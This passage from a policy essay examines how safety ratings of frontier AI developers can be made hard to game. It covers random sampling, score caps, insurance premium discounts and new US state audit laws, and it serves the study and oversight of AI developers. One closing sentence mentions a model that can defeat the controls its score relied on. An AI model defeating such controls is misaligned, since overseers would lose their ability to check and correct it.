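The comparison of announced and unannounced tests is probably the most useful, because it directly measures how much behaviour depends on being watched. In American hospitals, for example, deaths fell slightly during inspection weeks. But the comparison requires a fair number of tests. Suppose a developer contains 18 of 20 staged incidents when it knows that a test is coming and 11 of 20 when it doesn't. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about 3% of the time. If the results were 9 of 10 and 6 of 10, chance would produce such a gap about 30% of the time, and the rater couldn't conclude much.

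Closed findings are easier to check. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a company reports fixing all 40 serious weaknesses from a penetration test. An outside tester picks ten at random and repeats the attacks. Four still work, so the company's claim is false. The best estimate is that 16 of the 40 weaknesses remain, with a 95% confidence interval of 6 to 28.

When scores rise but test results don't improve, there is often more than one cause. The company may have improved only its documents, or attack methods may have improved as fast as its safeguards, so that the safeguards last no longer than before. A rater can distinguish the two by keeping the tools and instructions from an old test and rerunning it on the current safeguards. If these do no better against last year's attacks than the old safeguards did, the higher score probably reflects better documents.

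### Countermeasures and what they cost

A developer that chooses which records an assessor sees can hide its failures, so the assessor should choose them at random. Suppose a limit on outgoing data is missing from 4 of a developer's 40 networks. If the developer picks 10 networks for inspection, it can avoid all 4. If the assessor picks 10 at random, it has a 70% chance of finding at least one of them, and picking 20 raises the chance to 95%. Random selection also gives the developer a reason to apply the limit to all 40.

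The main drawback of sampling is the access it requires. The assessor needs a full list of networks, because a network missing from the list can't be sampled. Comparing the list with independent records, such as bills from cloud providers, would catch some omissions. Staff also have to retrieve records at short notice, which could be a burden at a small company.

Companies find it harder to prepare only for the assessment when they don't know which items will be scored. Suppose a rater publishes a bank of 60 items and draws 20 at random each year. If a company knew the 20 in advance, it could adopt only those practices and score 100% with a third of the full set. If it didn't know them and had adopted half of the 60, it should expect to score about 50%.

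Drawing items at random makes scores less comparable over time. In this example, the company's score would usually be between 32% and 68%, depending on which items were drawn, so it could rise or fall by 15 points from one year to the next even if the company's practices stayed the same. Raters can limit this by giving every developer the same items and keeping some of them fixed each year, though companies will then prepare hardest for the fixed ones.

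Capping the score stops a company from reaching the top with documents alone, so it has less reason to write them just for the assessor. For example, a developer's security score might be capped at 50 out of 100 until someone has shown that its controls worked when needed or tested. However, neither of the two main public ratings has much evidence of this kind, so most developers would hit the cap immediately and their scores would barely differ. A company that can't yet afford an outside test would also look the same as one that refuses it. The rater should publish the reason for each cap, and a central fund could pay for tests at smaller companies.

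Minimum levels prevent strengths elsewhere from hiding a dangerous weakness, but test results near the minimum depend partly on luck. Suppose a developer must stop at least 18 of 20 staged theft attempts. If its defences stop 95% of such attempts on average, it still has an 8% chance of failing. If they stop only 80%, it has a 21% chance of passing. Letting developers who fail try once more would cut the chance of wrongly failing the stronger developer to under 1%, but raise the chance of wrongly passing the weaker one to 37%. Which mistake is worse depends on the use. When assessing the protection of model weights, where one theft can be irreversible, a rater should probably accept more false failures or pay for more trials.

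A developer that reaches a minimum of 18 passes also has little reason to aim for 20 unless better results still raise its score. It therefore makes sense to set minimum levels for a few critical controls and still give credit for results above them.

Once nearly every company has full marks on an indicator, a rater can make the practice it measures a condition of receiving any rating, with no points attached, and check it at random every year or two. This is better than retiring the indicator, which could lead companies to abandon the practice.

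Indicators on which everyone does badly need different treatment. Stelling and colleagues found that nine of the twelve companies scored 0% on processes for identifying unknown risks and none scored above 10%. This criterion hardly separates the companies either, but dropping it would remove what little pressure they have to improve. Companies can clearly do better, at least on paper. An early version of OpenAI's framework had a dedicated workstream for finding new categories of risk, but the later version that SaferAI scored did not.

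A rating has to give companies enough credit for reporting their own near misses to outweigh the incentive to hide them. Suppose a company loses 10 points if an outsider discovers a near miss and 2 points if the company reports it first. If the chance of discovery is 10%, a company that stays silent loses only 1 point on average, so one that cares only about its score will say nothing. It will report only if the chance of discovery is above 20%. The rater can encourage reporting by deducting fewer points for early reports, deducting more for concealment, or detecting more near misses, for instance with planted faults.

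If the credit for reporting is too generous, companies may flood the rater with reports of trivial events. Giving credit for promptness and completeness, instead of for each report, reduces this risk. The credit should also never fully offset the penalty for a severe event, or a developer could improve its rating by having an accident and describing it well.

Unusually good evidence supports taking the choice of assessor away from the company. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) ran an experiment in which some plants instead had auditors who were assigned at random, paid from a central fund, and checked with repeat measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the legal limit, and the plants then polluted less. The experiment changed several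 things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the assignment alone.

Assessors would be harder to find for AI ratings than for pollution checks. Measuring pollution takes standard equipment, but few organisations can judge whether a frontier model's safeguards work, and many of those have worked for a developer or hope to. Regular rotation would also remove assessors just as they begin to understand a company's systems, and the higher assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues propose require years of familiarity. Staggering terms so that one member of a team leaves each year might help. Developers could pay into a common fund in proportion to their spending on computing.

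No rater has the resources to use all of these measures at once. Random sampling and independently assigned assessors seem the best place to start, because a score cap or a minimum level helps little if the company selects the evidence for it.

### Whether withheld criteria are fair

Companies can reasonably object to criteria they can't see. A developer may need a year or more to rebuild the network that holds its model weights, and it can't plan that work if the standard might change before it finishes. It also seems unjust for a company to lose customers or pay a higher premium for breaking a rule nobody told it about.

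Secrecy can also protect a bad rater, because outsiders couldn't tell whether the rater had applied a poor standard or favoured a company. Axios notes that the Future of Life Institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. Readers can take that into account because they can see the indicators and evidence.

Assessors can publish the standard while keeping the sample secret. A developer should know that every network with model weights needs a limit on outgoing data, but it does not need to know which networks the assessor will inspect. Students accept the same arrangement in exams, where they know the syllabus but not the questions. A developer that meets the whole standard does not need to prepare separately for the inspection.

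This reply works for withheld items only if they fall clearly within the published standard. Raters should release each year's items and results afterwards, without details that would help an attacker, and let companies appeal to someone outside the rating team. They should also announce changes to the standard early enough for companies to do the work involved, perhaps a year ahead for a new security architecture and a month for a revised contact list.

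Sometimes a new danger requires a test that no published standard covers, as the 2026 break-ins did for sealed test networks. The rater could run the test immediately and tell the developer the result, but leave it out of the score until the notice period ends. If the result reveals an urgent danger, the developer should still have to fix it at once. Exam boards similarly try out new questions that don't count towards the mark.

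## How far premiums and regulators should rely on the score

Even a score that predicts near misses leaves most of the differences between developers unexplained, so an insurer that gives a highly rated developer the full discount its score suggests will usually charge too little. An insurer that knows how strongly the score correlates with risk can calculate a smaller discount that fits the evidence.

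### Shrinking the discount

Suppose a developer scores two standard deviations above average, and high scores correlate with low risk at 0.35 (both numbers are invented). The insurer should expect the developer's risk to be only 0.7 standard deviations below average (0.35 × 2), because much of what makes a company safe or unsafe doesn't affect its score.

To turn this into a premium, the insurer also has to estimate how much loss rates differ between developers. Some may have several times the losses of others, so it is easier to work with the logarithm of the loss rate. If that logarithm has a standard deviation of 0.8, the developer's expected losses, as a share of those of a developer with an average score, are

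e^(−0.35 × 2 × 0.8) = e^(−0.56) = 0.57.

The justified discount is about 43%. An insurer that took the score at face value would assume a correlation of 1 and offer a discount of about 80%. Its premium would then cover little more than a third of the losses it should expect from that developer.

The table gives the discount for the same score under other assumptions.

| Correlation between score and risk | Loss rates differ little (0.4) | Middle case (0.8) | Loss rates differ a lot (1.2) |
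|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8% | 15% | 21% |
| 0.24 | 17% | 32% | 44% |
| 0.35 | 24% | 43% | 57% |
| 1 (face value) | 55% | 80% | 91% |

Anthropic has the highest score of the nine developers in the Future of Life Institute's index, about 1.6 standard deviations above their average. With the invented correlation of 0.35 and the middle case for loss rates, Anthropic would get a 37% discount on its premium, and Mistral, which has the lowest score, would pay a 37% surcharge.

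These percentages apply only to expected losses. A premium also covers expenses and the capital an insurer must hold in case of a very large claim, and a good score may not reduce either. If a $50 million premium includes $20 million for expected losses, a 43% discount on that part saves $8.6 million, or 17% of the whole premium.

The discount needs to be smaller still for catastrophe cover, because any test of the score will use near misses. Suppose the score has a correlation of 0.35 with near misses, near misses have a correlation of 0.5 with catastrophic losses, and the score is related to catastrophic losses only through near misses. The correlation between the score and catastrophic losses is then 0.35 × 0.5, or 0.175, and the discount falls from 43% to 24%.

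### Updating a judgement

Nobody knows the correlation for AI developers, so setting any discount requires judgement. An underwriter who thinks 0 and 0.35 are equally likely should average the two expected loss rates, which gives a discount of about 21%. Someone with a different view could defend a very different discount, so insurers should record their reasons and revise the discount as claims arrive.

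Insurers already have a method for this, called credibility weighting, which American actuaries developed in the 1910s for workers' compensation. It combines a customer's own record with a starting estimate:

new estimate = *Z* × own record + (1 − *Z*) × starting estimate

Here *Z* is *n*/(*n* + *k*), where *n* is the number of years of data and *k* is the weight, in years, of the starting estimate, as in the hierarchical model for near misses.

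Suppose the average developer makes four small claims a year, for example after its agents damage a customer's data. A highly rated developer starts with the 43% discount, so the insurer expects 2.3 claims a year. The developer then makes 15 claims over three years, or five a year. If *k* is 3, the insurer gives the record and the starting estimate equal weight, so the new estimate is 3.6 claims a year and the discount falls to 9%.

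The insurer can also revise the discount for everyone. In the example, each standard deviation of score lowers the logarithm of the loss rate by 0.28 (0.35 × 0.8). Suppose the underwriter gives this estimate a standard deviation of 0.2, and several years of claims then show no relationship between score and losses, with a standard error of 0.3. The claims get 31% of the weight (0.2² / (0.2² + 0.3²)), and the discount for a score two standard deviations above average falls from 43% to 32%.

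More years of claims would hardly help, because developers differ in many ways that the score doesn't capture. Even if the insurer knew each of the nine developers' loss rates exactly, the standard error would still be about 0.27, and the underwriter's initial judgement would keep nearly two thirds of the weight. An insurer that starts with too generous a discount may therefore take a very long time to discover the mistake.

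### How large the stakes should be

A larger discount gives developers more reason to improve, but also more reason to improve only their documents. Which effect is stronger depends on how often assessors can tell real improvements from improved documents. Suppose real improvements cost a developer $6 million a year, documents that earn the same score cost $1 million, and a developer caught with only documents loses the discount.

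| Value of the discount | Chance of being caught | Net gain from real improvements | Expected net gain from documents alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| $8.6 million | 10% | $2.6 million | $6.7 million |
| $8.6 million | 50% | $2.6 million | $3.3 million |
| $16 million | 10% | $10 million | $13.4 million |
| $16 million | 50% | $10 million | $7 million |

With the larger discount of $16 million, a developer does better by making real improvements if assessors catch half of the cheats, but not if they catch a tenth. But the score doesn't justify that discount, which is the 80% an insurer would give if it took the score at face value. The insurer can get the same result with the smaller discount by adding a $2 million penalty for false evidence. With that penalty, a developer that only produces documents gains just $2.3 million if assessors catch half of the cheats.

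Gaming also lowers the correlation on which the discount is based. If the correlation falls from 0.35 to 0.2 once money depends on the score, the justified discount falls from 43% to 27%. An insurer should therefore start below the calculated figure and re-estimate the correlation after the discount has been in force for some time.

### Near misses and the premium

Past near misses probably help predict losses, but charging developers more for reporting them would penalize those that look for them. If each reported incident added 2% to a $50 million premium, a developer that searched its records and found four, as Anthropic did in 2026, would pay $4 million more than one that never looked.

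It seems better to leave a developer's own reports out of the formula for its premium. The insurer can still combine reports from all developers to set the general level of premiums and to check whether the score works. It can also raise a developer's premium for things that depend less on the developer's candour, such as paid claims, failures in the insurer's own tests and reported weaknesses that the developer has not fixed by an agreed deadline.

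Leaving near misses out of the calculation makes premiums less accurate, because a developer with five near misses may pay the same as one with none. If an outside body could detect near misses equally well at every developer, the insurer could reasonably include them.

Concealing a near miss should be expensive for a developer, and insurers can already punish concealment by seeking to cancel a policy. In 2022, the insurer Travelers asked a US court to cancel a customer's cyber policy because the customer had overstated its use of multi-factor authentication, an extra login check, and the customer agreed to the cancellation. After an AI catastrophe, however, cancelling the developer's policy could leave victims unpaid. The policy could instead require the insurer to pay victims and let it recover the money from the developer if the developer had hidden a relevant near miss.

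### What insurers and standards assess now

Existing AI insurance mostly covers particular products. In 2018, Munich Re began insuring companies against underperforming AI, examining each system before covering it. The AI Underwriting Company, where two of Brundage's co-authors work, combines insurance for AI agents with an audit against its own standard, AIUC-1. A business could learn from such an audit whether a customer service agent is likely to leak data, but much less about whether the developer of the underlying model could lose control of that model.

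Anthropic obtained certification in 2025 under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Certification shows that a company has procedures for identifying and reviewing risks, but not that its controls work.

No insurer appears to have published a formula that ties a frontier developer's premium to a safety rating. For now, a rating may affect whether a developer can get cover more than it affects the premium. Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide quickly on insurers' requests to exclude AI risks, and to require frontier companies that sell to them to carry explicit AI cover. A developer that needs a policy to win a government contract would find it harder to refuse the insurer's auditor.

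### What an audit changes in law

Illinois is the first US state to require independent audits of frontier developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to hire an auditor every year from 2028. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The auditor may see unredacted documents, but the developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and can restrict note-taking.

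The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law, explains any material departures and assesses the developer's internal controls in detail. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

The main weakness is that developers write the safety frameworks they have to follow, so a developer with lax thresholds could pass the audit. The law also doesn't require a grade or a staged attack. But a rater could learn a lot from the auditor's account of its methods and from developers' published departures from their frameworks.

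A successful audit doesn't protect the developer from lawsuits, because the Act leaves rights and remedies under existing law unchanged. A developer that skips the audit, fails to report a critical safety incident or breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. These fines are small compared with the $8.6 million discount in the example, so insurers can't rely on them to deter concealment.

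California passed two laws in September 2026 that mainly concern the auditors. One of them, SB 813, gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for independent verification organisations, which are auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), doesn't require any developer to hire one. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The text doesn't mention the audit's result, so courts will have to decide how much a bad result counts against the developer.

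The companion law requires anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with state law to register from 2029. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), audit reports must describe any material gaps in the auditor's evidence or access, which would help a rater decide how much to trust the report. Auditors can't assess their own work, and people who worked on the subject of an audit must wait 12 months before taking part in it. An earlier version would also have made auditors wait 12 months before taking a job with a company they had audited, but the final law bans taking such a job only during the audit. Brundage and colleagues recommend waiting periods in both directions, since an auditor who hopes for a job may be lenient with the company.

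The White House accord of 29 September has no legal force, but its wording is closer to what a rater needs. Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI agreed to have outsiders assess whether their controls are "operating as intended" (quoted in The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). That is a check of operating effectiveness, whereas Illinois mainly requires a check of compliance. However, Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord sets no common auditor or testing method, so the results may not be comparable. Four of the Institute's nine rated developers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai) didn't sign.

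Besides the end-of-year deadline for hiring auditors, the signatories agreed at a meeting on 3 December to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Their board committees will aim to meet by then.

Congress could still change the state rules before the first Illinois audit. The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new third-party auditing duties on developers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), though one of its sponsors proposed in November that stronger state laws should stand. In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, Keith (2026) reports that an industry representative worried that conflicting state rules are costly for smaller companies, and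 that a Utah legislator replied that a three-year bar on state action would be "a lifetime in AI". Illinois can already let developers comply with a federal law instead of its own rules if the federal law requires equivalent audits and incident reports.

### Whether a rating should give legal protection

According to the drafting history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an early version of the bill would have required courts to presume that a developer took reasonable care if a state-approved private body had certified its model at the time the model injured someone. The injured person could have tried to prove otherwise. Legislators later removed this presumption.

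The argument for offering such protection now is that developers otherwise gain little from an audit, which creates a written record of weaknesses that a claimant's lawyers could use. Protection might persuade more developers to take part, and raters need their data to find out whether scores work. With only nine developers, proof that the scores work could take decades. Until then, courts would have to decide what counted as reasonable care after harm had occurred, perhaps with less technical help than an auditor could have given beforehand.

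The argument for waiting is that liability makes developers careful. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer expects to pay $100 million a year in damages, and a $7 million safeguard would prevent a tenth of the harm. The safeguard would save the developer $10 million, more than it costs. If certification halves the developer's chance of having to pay, the saving falls to $5 million and the developer has no financial reason to buy the safeguard. A certifier could require it, but only if the certifier knew that it mattered. The Institute's index, for example, had missed sealed test networks.

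Standards for the auditors are also missing. Citizen Portal, a website that summarises public meetings, reports that the California Chamber of Commerce called AB 1405 premature because there were no objective standards for judging the quality of AI auditors. The Chamber was objecting to a registry, but its objection applies more strongly to legal protection, because a poor audit could then leave an injured person without compensation.

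It seems right to wait for better evidence before granting a presumption of reasonable care, because an injured person who loses a case can't recover damages when that evidence arrives. Waiting is less justified for small premium discounts, which an insurer can change at the next renewal. The rewards could therefore increase as the evidence improves, as in this untested example.

| Evidence behind the score | Insurer | Regulator | Court |
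|---|---|---|---|
| Documents only | Changes the expected-loss part of the premium by up to 10% | Inspects low scorers first, without reducing anyone's inspections | May consider the audit |
| Independent tests show that critical controls work | Changes it by up to 25% | Also reduces paperwork for high scorers | May give the audit more weight |
| Scores fixed in advance have predicted near misses better than simple rivals in two separate periods | Uses the measured correlation | Reduces routine inspections but keeps random ones | Presumes reasonable care, only for the kinds of harm tested |

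Regulators should be slower than insurers to reward a high score. Even if the correlation between high scores and low risk were 0.35, about 39% of the developers in the better half on scores would be in the worse half on risk, and regulators would inspect some of them less often. Using the score to add inspections for low scorers is much safer, because a mistake mainly wastes inspectors' time.

Auditors may need legal protection sooner than developers do. Brundage and colleagues propose protecting good-faith auditors and safety researchers who follow established best practices. They also propose a body that can withdraw an auditor's accreditation, like the one that oversees auditors of American public companies. Both measures would encourage better scrutiny without reducing a developer's liability to the people it harms.

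Few developers could reach the second row of the table before 2028. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* points out that Illinois's start date gives the field about a year and a half to build the necessary expertise. It should also be possible to move a developer back down, for example if it conceals a near miss or releases a model that can defeat the controls its score was based on.
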